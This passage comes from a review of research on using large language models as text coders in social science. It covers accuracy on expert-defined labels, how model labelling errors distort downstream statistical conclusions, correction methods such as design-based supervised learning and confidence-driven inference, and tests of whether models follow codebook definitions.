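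Some of the tweets were ambiguous, as the rival view would suggest. ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can overlap, yet the gold data for this task gives each tweet only one. One tweet claims that a Jewish professor at Harvard wants to abolish the white race. Its gold label is white grievance, but a coder who thought the claim distorted the professor's views could defend "stereotypes and misinformation". Ambiguity cannot fully explain the prompted models' low scores, however. The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 62.5, almost twice as much as any prompted model, so the texts must have contained regularities that the prompted models did not use. The gap was just as wide on empathy, at 71.6 against 35.9.

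A fine-tuned model can outperform a prompted one by learning patterns that have nothing to do with the concept. The rarest hate categories had too few tweets, so ElSherief and colleagues added tweets selected by a BERT classifier and posts from two other datasets, and had their assistants label them. This raised the number of threats from 57 to 666. ElSherief and colleagues warn that the selected tweets may be easier than average and that the outside posts contain accidental patterns. Only the fine-tuned model can learn these patterns from the training data, because the prompted model isn't trained on it.

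Their own BERT classifiers also had trouble with words for social groups, and tended to mark tweets containing them as hateful, and as stereotypes in particular. Those classifiers had trained on thousands of correctly labelled examples, so a model can overuse the stereotype label even after extensive training on the expert's meaning.

### Examples, size and discipline

Ziems and colleagues added three or five labelled examples to the prompts for the six FLAN models, with erratic results. Such examples ought to help if the trouble is that a model doesn't know what the expert means. The table gives macro-F1 for the two largest models.

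| Task | Model | No examples | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | FLAN-XXL | 35.9 | 29.8 | 28.2 |
| Empathy | FLAN-UL2 | 34.7 | 41.5 | 39.6 |
| Implicit hate | FLAN-XXL | 29.6 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| Implicit hate | FLAN-UL2 | 32.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 |
| Misinformation | FLAN-XXL | 69.6 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Misinformation | FLAN-UL2 | 77.4 | 53.7 | 76.4 |

On both expert tasks, examples helped one model and hurt the other. FLAN-UL2's sudden drop on misinformation, where the labels need little explaining, suggests that the model sometimes mishandled the longer prompt itself. The experiment was also a weak test of the idea, because five examples cannot illustrate even the six categories of hate, let alone 23 dialect labels, and don't amount to the practice the research assistants had.

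Larger FLAN models generally did better, typically gaining about 5 points for each tenfold increase in size. But on emotion, the second-smallest model already scored 63.8, only 7 points behind the largest. On implicit hate, the same model scored 14.4, and scores rose to 32.3 at the fourth-smallest model, then stopped rising. This roughly fits the view that everyday labels are easy to learn and expert ones are not, although six models from one family can't establish it.

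Size mattered less among OpenAI's models. The 001 series barely improved from its smallest model to its largest. The next version of the largest model, davinci-002, scored 11 points higher on average. It had been trained on code as well as prose, and on more examples of following instructions. The training on code helped with tasks that require JSON, which the older model often failed to produce at all. The score on one such task, event arguments, rose from 8.6 to 21.6.

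Academic discipline made no clear difference. When Ziems and colleagues grouped the tasks by field, the ranges of scores overlapped heavily. Political science included both misinformation, which had the highest score of all, and implicit hate, while psychology included both emotion and empathy. They caution that these groupings depend on which datasets they chose, but the contrasts within fields do favour their account. Researchers can learn more about how well a model will do on a task from who defined the labels than from the task's field.

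### How well the explanation fits all the tasks

Ziems and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the results. They did not have anyone rate the tasks beforehand for how far each label departed from ordinary usage, and with 20 varied tasks it is easy to find a story that fits the extremes. The tasks in the middle and at the bottom fit less well. These are the five with poor agreement:

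| Task | Kappa | What the coder decides |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.04 | Whether a reply explores the other person's situation |
| Toxicity | 0.11 | Whether a conversation will later turn toxic |
| Persuasion in conversation | 0.14 | Whether an argument changed the other person's mind |
| Semantic change | 0.14 | Whether a word has the same sense in two texts |
| Dialect features | 0.15 | Which grammatical feature a sentence shows |

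Only the empathy and dialect tasks depend on expert categories. The toxicity and persuasion tasks require the model to predict outcomes that lie outside the text it reads, and knowing the definition of "toxic" would not help it predict how people on Wikipedia will behave later. The semantic change task doesn't require special vocabulary either.

There are also exceptions in the other direction. The persuasion task uses strategies from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including "scarcity", which Ziems and colleagues cite as an example of a label with a non-standard definition. GPT-4 still scored 56.4 on the task, above the fine-tuned baseline, with a kappa of 0.51. It also scored 44.9 on film tropes despite the dozens of possible labels. The politeness task used the labels polite, neutral and impolite, and its coders were crowd workers judging by workplace norms. GPT-3.5 correctly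 identified just 9 per cent of the impolite requests and often called them neutral, so models evidently fall back on bland labels with everyday categories too.

By a rough count, four of the 17 tasks with a kappa clearly use categories defined by experts: dialect features, empathy, implicit hate and persuasion strategies. One of these four reached a kappa of 0.40, compared with seven of the other 13. The difference fits the view but supports it only weakly, because about a third of random draws of four tasks from the 17 would include at most one that reached 0.40.

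The scores can't isolate the effect of definitions because the tasks also differ in the number of labels, the length of the text, the quality of the gold labels and whether the text contains the answer. Misinformation detection is a poor example of an easy task, since a headline alone seldom shows whether its article is accurate. A model may have known the facts, recognized the style of dubious headlines or seen the dataset in training. Ziems and colleagues raise this last possibility for all their tests. Some of the weak scores could also be explained by models not knowing the relevant facts.

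Models can also score low where the categories need no expert to explain them, as in event argument extraction. In one example, a news report describes how the Taliban killed more than 100 members of the Afghan security forces in Maidan Wardak province, and the model must fill in fields for the victim, place, killer and medical issue. But the full scheme has 67 event types in a three-level hierarchy, the answer must be valid JSON, and the gold record in this example leaves the place undefined although the report names one. Ziems and colleagues attribute the low scores to the task's complicated structure.

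A convincing test would change only the definitions and keep the texts and the number of labels constant, which this study was not designed to do.

### Scores below chance

GPT-4's results raise a different doubt, about whether some of the low scores measure understanding at all. On seven of the labelling tasks, GPT-4 did worse than random guessing. One might suppose that it had a favourite label and overused it, as GPT-3.5 did with stereotypes, but this can be checked. Suppose a test has k labels with equal numbers of texts, and a coder gives every text the same label. That label has an F1 of 2/(k + 1), and all the others have an F1 of zero, so

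macro-F1 = 2 / (k(k + 1))

A model that always gives the same answer gets a macro F1 score of 33.3 out of 100 when there are two equally common labels, 16.7 when there are three and 4.8 when there are six. Some of the weaker models scored exactly these values. The smallest FLAN model, for instance, got 33.3 on misinformation and 16.7 on empathy. GPT-4 scored below these values on five tasks.

| Task | Random guessing | Same label every time | GPT-4 |
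|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| Persuasion in conversation | 50.0 | 33.3 | 28.6 |
| Semantic change | 50.0 | 33.3 | 21.2 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 16.7 | 6.4 |
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

GPT-4 probably scored this badly because many of its answers matched none of the permitted labels, and the scoring program, which compared strings of characters, marked them wrong. If its labels had been valid, it would have had to err systematically to score this low. That is hard to believe for misinformation, where there are only two labels and a model would have to distinguish them well to pick the wrong one reliably. An older OpenAI model, davinci-003, scored 73.7 on the same headlines. Each GPT-4 score averages five wordings of the prompt, so a couple of wordings that failed completely could account for much of the shortfall.

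Ziems and colleagues do not explain these scores. Refusals are one possible cause, given what happened with offensive language in the early trials. Another is the wording of the hate prompt in the preprint, which asked for "one or more" of the options. If GPT-4 named two categories, a program expecting one letter may have rejected the answer, even if one of the two was correct. Neither explanation would cover all five tasks.

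The same problem affects other findings in the study. Ziems and colleagues report little benefit from GPT-4 over the smaller GPT-3.5, but that comparison includes the five tasks above. They also report that examples improved persuasion scores for five of the six FLAN models. The smallest model's score rose from 9.2 to 55.9 with three examples. Repeating one valid label would have scored 33.3, so much of the gain must have come from showing the model what a valid answer looks like, and 55.9 is still close to guessing.

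GPT-4's score of 3.7 on implicit hate is therefore poor evidence that it misunderstood white grievance. GPT-3.5's errors on the same task are better evidence of misunderstanding, because it did return valid labels and its mistakes were heavily skewed towards the familiar label.

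## The view that agreement with human labels is the wrong test

Supporters of both views described so far judge a model by how often its labels match a person's. Other researchers think this is the wrong test, because social scientists rarely care about the label on a single text. They want to know, for example, whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's, or whether a reading programme improves children's essays. On this view, labels matter only for the statistical conclusions researchers draw from them, called downstream inferences. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that researchers should start by stating their target of inference, because it determines how they need to validate the model.

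### How accurate labels can create a false difference

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts from each of two groups of politicians and wants to compare how often the groups use hostile language. In each group, 20 per cent of the texts are actually hostile. In group A, the model finds 90 per cent of the hostile texts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Group B uses more sarcasm, and the model finds only 80 per cent of its hostile texts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

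| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hostile texts the model finds | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| Other texts it flags | 400 | 800 |
| Measured share | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 88% |

The groups now appear to differ by 2 percentage points. If they were the same and the labels were correct, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples, so the researcher would report a significant difference that does not exist. Yet the labels are 91 per cent accurate overall, and their kappa of 0.73 is higher than the trained research assistants achieved on implicit hate.

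The damage comes from differential error, meaning error rates that vary with the thing under study. If the model found 85 per cent of hostile texts and wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of the others in both groups, it would again be 91 per cent accurate. The measured share would be 23 per cent in each group, so the comparison would be right even though the level was wrong. Equal error rates do shrink real differences, and at these rates a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 7.75.

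Labelling more texts does not remove the false gap and makes it look more certain. A 2-point gap would not be statistically significant with 1,000 texts per group, but a gap of less than half a point would be significant with 100,000 per group.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws on a formal analysis by Ludwig and colleagues to argue that even a model with 95 per cent accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias". This is too strong when researchers compare shares between groups and the model is 95 per cent accurate within each group, because each measured share can then be off by at most 5 points. But if the model is only 95 per cent accurate overall, the error for a small group can be much larger. If a minority wrote 5 per cent of the texts, the model could mislabel all of that minority's texts and still be 95 per cent accurate overall.

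A more accurate coder can give a worse estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 medical records from a study of whether a new drug causes a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. The least accurate of three coders, which flipped 15 per cent of labels at random, came closest with an estimate of 0.62. A second coder was 93.6 per cent accurate but missed side effects mainly in patients who took the drug, and its estimate was 0.37. A third was 93.8 per cent accurate but missed them mainly in the other patients, and its estimate was 1.43.

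### Published studies with the labels replaced

Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of eight models. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' essays, and the original effect size was 0.44 for writing on social studies. The scores from all eight models also showed a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the raters' but produced only a modest estimate. The largest estimate came from Gemma-3-27B, whose scores correlated less well.

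The second study concerned economic news on Russian state television. Rozenas and Stukal had originally found that reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to mention Russian officials alongside good news than bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it, including Gemma-3-27B, which had come closest to the human result in the schools study. The original television labels came from crowd workers and may be wrong, but models that reach opposite conclusions from the same texts cannot all be right.

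A similar reversal occurred on a task with everyday labels. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) studied whether news headlines about global warming were more likely to treat it as a serious concern if they used words such as "expert" or "proven". Across 2,300 headlines, those with such words were less likely to do so according to the human labels, but more likely according to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's kappa with the human coders was 0.57, the highest among the study's three datasets and close to the 0.58 that Ziems and colleagues had reported for stance, one of their stronger tasks.

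### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

These cases could be exceptions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure how often such errors occur. The title alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. With a language model, they can also change the data by changing the model or the prompt. Even an honest researcher may choose a combination of model and prompt that gives a misleading result.

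Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, survey answers and tweets about content moderation from Gilardi and colleagues' study. They had 18 models, ranging from open models with a billion parameters to GPT-4o, label the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how common a label was in two parts of a dataset. About half the comparisons used information supplied with the data, such as whether a manifesto was Conservative or Labour. The others split the texts by keyword, for example by whether a tweet mentioned Trump.

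For each hypothesis, they ran the same logistic regression first with the human labels and then with a model's:

logit P(label = 1) = a + b × group

Here b measures how strongly the label is associated with the group, and it counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion in three cases:

| With human labels | With the model's labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
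| No significant difference | Significant difference | False positive (Type I) |
| Significant difference | No significant difference | Missed effect (Type II) |
| Significant difference | Significant, in the opposite direction | Wrong sign (Type S) |

The overall risk is

risk = (false positive rate + missed effect rate + wrong sign rate) / 2

The false positive rate is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, and the other two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which the labels showed one. The risk is therefore an average that gives the two sets equal weight, however many hypotheses each contains.

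| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The strongest models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about half the time, which is hardly better than random labels. Random labels miss nearly every real effect, but they produce far fewer false positives than GPT-4o because they rarely differ between the groups. This suggests that many of GPT-4o's false positives come from labelling errors that differ between the groups.

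Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 40 per cent on average. Only 2.7 per cent of these estimates were within 10 per cent of the value from the human labels.

The risk of a wrong conclusion varied widely by task. It was as low as 5 per cent for detecting humour and exceeded 65 per cent for some models on ideology in tweets, a detailed set of frames, factuality and detailed manifesto topics. This partly fits the view that expert categories are harder. But labels that scored well could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one essay-coding task, some sets of labels had an F1 score of 0.93, averaged across categories and weighted by frequency, but gave the wrong conclusion half the time.

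Baumann and colleagues then tried to predict which conclusions would be wrong. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the variance their regression explained.

| Factor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference to find | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Model's F1 on the task | 7.7% |
| Which model | 2.5% |
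| Examples in the prompt, and its level of detail | About 0.1% |

The regression explained only 15 per cent of the total variance, so F1 accounted for about 1 per cent of the total. The figure for prompts is probably too low, since a better prompt can raise F1, which is counted separately. Still, a researcher who knows the task, the model, the score and the prompt can say little about whether a particular conclusion will hold. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70 per cent.

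A researcher could easily, and deliberately, choose a model and prompt that give a desired result. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 98 per cent of the hypotheses with a difference, at least one combination failed to show it, and for 68 per cent at least one reversed it.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

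If the aim is a sound conclusion rather than a sound label for every text, a researcher can measure the model's errors on a sample and remove their effect from the estimate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this design-based supervised learning. Experts code a random sample of the texts. A statistical model trained on that sample then predicts the expert label of every text from the language model's label and other information. Each text receives a corrected value, which the researcher uses in the regression in place of a label:

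corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text entered the sample. For a text outside the sample, R is 0 and the corrected value is g. For a text in the sample, the formula adds the prediction error to g, multiplied by 1/π so that it also stands for errors in texts that no expert read. Across all possible samples, R/π averages 1, so g cancels out and the corrected value equals Y on average, however bad the predictions are.

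In the example of the two groups, suppose experts code one text in twenty, or about 500 per group, and let g be the language model's own label. A sampled text that the model wrongly flagged gets the value 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. A sampled hostile text that it missed gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. In group B, the model flagged 2,400 texts, and a typical sample would contain 40 of its 800 false alarms and 20 of its 400 misses. Each false alarm lowers the total by 20 and each miss raises it by 20:

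2,400 − (40 × 20) + (20 × 20) = 2,000

This is the true number, 20 per cent of the texts. In group A, the sum is 2,200 − 400 + 200, which is also 2,000, so the false gap disappears.

The drawback of the correction is that a few errors in the sample now have a large effect on the estimate. The true gap between the groups is zero, and this table shows the average estimate of that gap and the usual 95 per cent margin of error.

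| Method | Average estimated gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 2.0 points | ±1.2 |
| Expert labels only, 500 per group | 0 | ±5.0 |
| Both, with the correction | 0 | ±3.8 |

Egami and colleagues require the researcher to know every text's chance of entering the sample and to keep it above zero. Picking interesting texts by hand would invalidate the method. They also divide the texts into five parts and predict each part's labels from expert labels in the other four, so that no text's own expert label affects its prediction. Fang and colleagues' tutorial demonstrates two software packages for such corrections, dsl and ppi_py.

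Egami and colleagues tested the method on data from Ziems and colleagues, whose preprint had suggested that 70 per cent accuracy might be enough for some population estimates. They used labels from FLAN-UL2, with 100 gold labels for the correction, to estimate how common each category was. Coverage is how often a 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true value, so it should be close to 95 per cent. The typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points.

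| Task | Accuracy | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Typical error, uncorrected | Gold labels only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 1% | 96% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 67% | 94% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Empathy | 40% | 0% | 95% | 24.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Implicit hate | 36% | 17% | 94% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Misinformation had the highest score of any task in the original study, yet the interval from uncorrected labels almost never contained the true share. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, so they could suit someone who wants a rough figure and doesn't need a valid interval. On empathy, the model's labels were too poor to add anything to the 100 gold labels, but with the correction they did no harm.

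### Choosing which texts people code

A random sample spends much of the experts' time on texts the model labels correctly. The confidence-driven inference of Gligorić and colleagues directs more of that time to texts where the model is likely to be wrong. The researcher first asks the model for a label and then for the probability that the label is correct. As human labels come in, a second program learns how stated confidence relates to actual error, and a text's chance of going to a human coder rises with the square root of its predicted squared error. Those chances are known, so the researcher can still correct for them. To estimate how common a label is, the formula is

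estimate = average over all texts of [λM + (R / π) × (Y − λM)]

where M is the model's label and the other symbols are as before. The new term, λ, runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the model's labels count. At 0, the estimate uses only human labels. The method chooses the λ with the smallest expected error, so in large samples bad model labels should not make the estimate worse than ignoring them would.

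Gligorić and colleagues applied this to five quantities, using GPT-4o and about 500 human labels and aiming for 90 per cent coverage. The gains in the table show how many more human labels a researcher would need to reach the same precision without the model. The random-sample version used λ = 1.

| Quantity | Coverage, model's labels alone | Coverage, confidence-driven | Gain, random sample | Gain, confidence-driven |
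|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 52% | 95% | −17% | 30% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 69% | 94% | −8% | 319% |
| Assertive words and global warming | 0% | 96% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 2% | 97% | 21% | 30% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 90% | 91% | 61% | 64% |

The negative figures mean that adding the model's labels made the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. Gligorić and colleagues equate the random-sample version with the method of Egami and colleagues, but the random-sample version doesn't train g on expert labels, a step that can reduce the influence of poor model labels.

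### False positives against missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels, including both corrections, and found none that reduced every kind of error. When they replaced some of a model's labels with human ones, 30 to 38 per cent of the hypotheses where no difference existed still came out as significant. With only 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference cut this to the intended 5 per cent. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects and wrong signs by as much as 60 percentage points.

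In the two-group example, a researcher using the corrected margin of ±3.8 points would usually miss a real gap of 3 points. The uncorrected margin of ±1.2 is narrow enough to detect a gap of that size, but it could also lead the researcher to report a false gap as real. The corrected margin is wide because the researcher knows little about the errors.

Human labels alone did surprisingly well. A random sample of 1,000 human labels reduced the overall risk to about 20 per cent, lower than any method that involved a model. A sample of 100 gave false positives for about 10 per cent of the hypotheses where there was no difference. Choosing the model that scored best on a human-labelled sample helped much less, lowering the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

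This seems to contradict the evidence that a corrected combination is at least as precise as human labels alone. But the theoretical guarantees hold for large samples, and they concern the precision of an estimate rather than whether it crosses a threshold. The corrections also help little when the model's labels are poor, as the empathy results show, and these tests averaged over many difficult tasks. Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference when a false discovery would be worse than a missed effect. If a missed effect would be worse, they suggest an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels, which leaves the false positive rate high.

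### Errors in the reference

All these error rates are calculated by treating the conclusion from human labels as correct, but human coders also make mistakes, possibly differential ones. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but over a third of their tasks had only one reference label per text, so they could not check for disagreement there. They accept that their error rates could be too high or too low, but report that the rates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the reference labels. Human error cannot explain all of the measured error, because one of the riskiest tasks, identifying ideology in tweets, had objectively correct labels.

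The filtering also weakens another of their findings, that tasks with high human agreement are no safer than the rest. Many tasks had perfect agreement only because the contested texts had been removed, which leaves little variation in agreement to compare.

A significance threshold can exaggerate disagreement as well. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the two results are almost the same, yet the second counts as a missed effect. The keyword comparisons may have increased the disagreement further, because the model sees the word that defines the groups, which may affect its labels. These points cast doubt on the exact figure of 31 per cent, but they do not explain reversed signs or the errors that remained common when p-values were far from 0.05.

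Any fault in the gold labels carries over into the corrections. If the experts overlooked a tenth of the hostile texts in group B and none in group A, the corrected shares would be 20 per cent for A and 18 per cent for B, another false difference. A bad codebook can have this effect even when the experts are careful. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) traced some of the errors under two published codebooks to vague or conflicting rules. Revising those rules reduced the errors on new texts.

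Correction also assumes that every text has one correct label to recover, which Nakamura and colleagues dispute. In place of a corrected estimate, they propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which give the range of results that defensible labels allow. For the share of texts with a given label, the bounds are

lower bound = clear positives / all texts

upper bound = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts

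Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 texts. In group A, 1,800 are clearly hostile and 400 could be read as hostile or not. In group B, 1,700 are clearly hostile and 600 are ambiguous. Hostile texts then make up 18 to 22 per cent of group A and 17 to 23 per cent of group B, so either group could have the higher share.

To avoid reading every text to find the ambiguous ones, Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a first guess. They then have people judge a random sample and use those judgments to correct the guess, with the formula Egami and colleagues use for labels. The bounds also work for regressions. A linear regression coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so labelling ambiguous texts 1 where the weight is negative and 0 where it is positive gives the lower bound. Reversing those labels gives the upper bound.

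They applied this to 4,525 passages from the climate speeches, with estimates for small island states and for the permanent members of the Security Council. Design-based supervised learning and the uncorrected model labels both gave much narrower ranges than the bounds, but only by assuming that every passage had one correct label. The bounds allow for the extreme case in which every ambiguous text has the label that moves the result furthest, so they may be too wide to be informative when many texts are ambiguous. The bounds also depend on a researcher's judgement of what is ambiguous, and Nakamura and colleagues advise counting a text as ambiguous when in doubt.

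### Newer models

The newest models Baumann and colleagues tested date from early to mid-2025, and several generations have followed. In their data, the benefit of added size shrank as models grew. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama models by nearly 14 points, while going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by only 5. Because these models date from roughly the same period, the comparison cannot show what later training methods would achieve.

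The evidence from 2026 is more limited. Yang and Wang used eight models, all of them open, so their reversed result does not show how the strongest commercial models would behave. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) reports a better outcome on a different task, writing code to prepare survey data for analysis. Data prepared by Gemma 4 31B gave exactly the right coefficients in all six regressions the study checked. Data from the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, looked plausible and produced no error messages, but reversed the sign of one coefficient. None of these studies retests the 2,361 hypotheses with the best models of 2026, so the 31 per cent figure describes an earlier generation of models.

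New model releases also offer some protection against deliberate abuse. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to running their analysis on a model that does not yet exist, which stops them from searching for a prompt that gives the result they want. The study followed this rule itself, and six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result with an existing model did not produce one with the first eligible model released afterwards.

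## Whether models follow the definitions they are given

The view that models fail on expert categories rests on the claim that they label texts by the ordinary meaning of a label's name, even when the prompt contains an expert's definition. Accuracy scores can't settle whether this is true, because the name and the definition lead to the same label for most texts. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tested the claim more directly by changing the codebook while keeping the texts the same.

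Whether a model follows the definition it is given matters when two projects use the same word for different things. The Crowd Counting Consortium would record a crowd cheering a new law outside a parliament as a rally, one of several kinds of protest in its data. CAMEO excludes gatherings in support of a policy from its protest category and codes them as diplomatic cooperation. In a city with 60 gatherings against the government and 40 in its favour, a researcher would count 100 protests under the Consortium's scheme and 60 under CAMEO's. A model that relied on its general sense of "protest" would give the same number under both. If the model counted all 100, and a researcher using CAMEO wanted to know whether protests reduce a government's vote share, the 40 supportive gatherings could hide the effect.

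### Seven tests of a codebook

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, *Political Analysis*, 2025) uses three English-language datasets: the Pakistan violence data, whose codebook has 12 labels; the Consortium's protest reports, with 8; and 13 party manifestos from the Manifesto Project, with 142. The Manifesto Project's trained coders give a policy label to each sentence or part of a sentence. All four models were open and had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, small enough for a consumer graphics card.

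Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of how a model handles a codebook. The first four don't need gold labels, so a researcher can run them before paying anyone to label data.

| Test | What the researcher does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Checks the output against the list of labels | Every answer contains a valid label |
| 2. Definition recovery | Shows the model a definition copied from the codebook | It returns that definition's label |
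| 3. Codebook examples | Shows the model an example copied from the codebook | It returns that example's label |
| 4. Order | Reverses or shuffles the entries | No label changes |
| 5. Exclusion | Adds an arbitrary exception to the codebook | The label changes only where the exception applies |
| 6. Generic labels | Replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Accuracy stays the same |
| 7. Swapped labels | Exchanges the names among the definitions | Labels follow the definitions |

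The tests used the Pakistan data. Three of the four models did well on the first three tests, which require little more than matching a passage to its copy in the prompt. The fourth, OLMo-7B, did so badly that it was dropped. All four models changed some of their labels when the order of the entries changed.

To apply the exclusion test to the Pakistani schoolboys' demonstration, a researcher would add the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the report, and the note "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" to the entry for violent political demonstrations. Each addition can be present or absent, which gives four versions of the task.

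| | Codebook without the note | Codebook with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Report without the elephants | Violent political demonstration | Violent political demonstration |
| Report with the elephants | Violent political demonstration | Any other label |

A model has to get all four right to pass, because it can get three right by ignoring the note, by dropping the label at any mention of an elephant, or by dropping it whenever the note is present. Halterman and Keith ran this test on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, and both did poorly. Some of their failures may have been ordinary coding mistakes, since Mistral-7B labelled only about half of the Pakistan reports correctly in the first place.

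Both models also did worse with generic or swapped labels. When Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook one at a time, Mistral-7B even scored higher with label names alone than with names and definitions together. Its written answers suggest that it relied on the label names instead of the definitions. It labeled a news story "rally" because the word appeared in the first sentence, although the story fitted the definition of a demonstration. It also classified a manifesto's promise of more education funding as welfare, although the codebook entry for welfare explicitly excludes education.

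The table gives weighted F1, in which common labels count for more than rare ones. The last column shows results for Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on each dataset's labelled examples, with the codebook in every prompt.

| Dataset | Most common label every time | Llama-8B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
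| Party manifestos | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The best zero-shot score was 0.65, on US protests, but a coder who answered "protest" every time would have scored 0.51. The manifesto scores are low partly for reasons unrelated to definitions. In a sample Halterman and Keith checked by hand, 45 per cent of Mistral-7B's answers broke the instructions, for instance by giving two labels or inventing one. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, later used the same model on manifesto sentences with a shorter list of 49 labels. The model scored 0.39 with the label names alone and 0.40 with definitions added, so shortening the list seems to have helped far more than adding definitions.

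### Richer codebooks and a hunger strike

A poor result with one codebook might only mean that the codebook was badly written for a model. Layout alone can matter. When Halterman and Keith rearranged the Consortium's codebook into separate definitions and clarifications, Mistral-7B's score on US protests rose from 0.51 to 0.65. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studied the codebook's content as well as its layout, using four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

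Their task was political event coding, in which the model reads a news sentence with two marked actors and labels what the first did to the second. The 15 labels come from PLOVER, a scheme based on CAMEO, and depend on whether an action has happened yet. He and colleagues illustrate this with Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who went on hunger strike in prison over abuses by the security forces.

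| What the sentence reports | Label |
|---|---|
| Sidhoum announces that he will begin a hunger strike | Threaten |
| Sidhoum stages a hunger strike | Protest |
| Sidhoum ends his hunger strike after negotiations | Yield |

The middle sentence is shortened from a real news report, and He and colleagues made up the other two. All three are about a hunger strike, so a coder who went by topic would call each one a protest.

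He and colleagues compared three prompts. The first listed only the label names, the second added short definitions, and the third also included worked examples, guidance on promised and completed actions, and rules for labels that coders often confuse. Under one such rule, sending peacekeepers to help counts as aid, not military mobilisation. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the four models. For the coarser scores, He and colleagues merged the 15 labels into cooperation and conflict, or into verbal and material forms of each.

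| Prompt | 2 groups | 4 groups | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Short definitions | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Definitions, examples and rules | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

On the 15 labels, scores rose from 0.457 to 0.633, and every model did best with the most detailed prompt. The codebook made little difference in telling cooperation from conflict, which most readers could do without one. It helped most with the finer distinctions, as one would expect if the models were using it. The models still scored well below an older system, in which researchers had turned the codebook into hand-written statements and a decision tree, which scored 0.824 on the same texts.

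He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the richest codebook without changing any names or definitions. On a subset of 312 sentences, this changed 21.2 per cent of the labels, or about 66 per model. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, a net gain of about two sentences, because the other changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes, which might have altered the results of a regression. With the short definitions, reversing the order changed 25.5 per cent of the labels, so the richer codebook made the models slightly less sensitive to order.

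### When the name and the definition disagree

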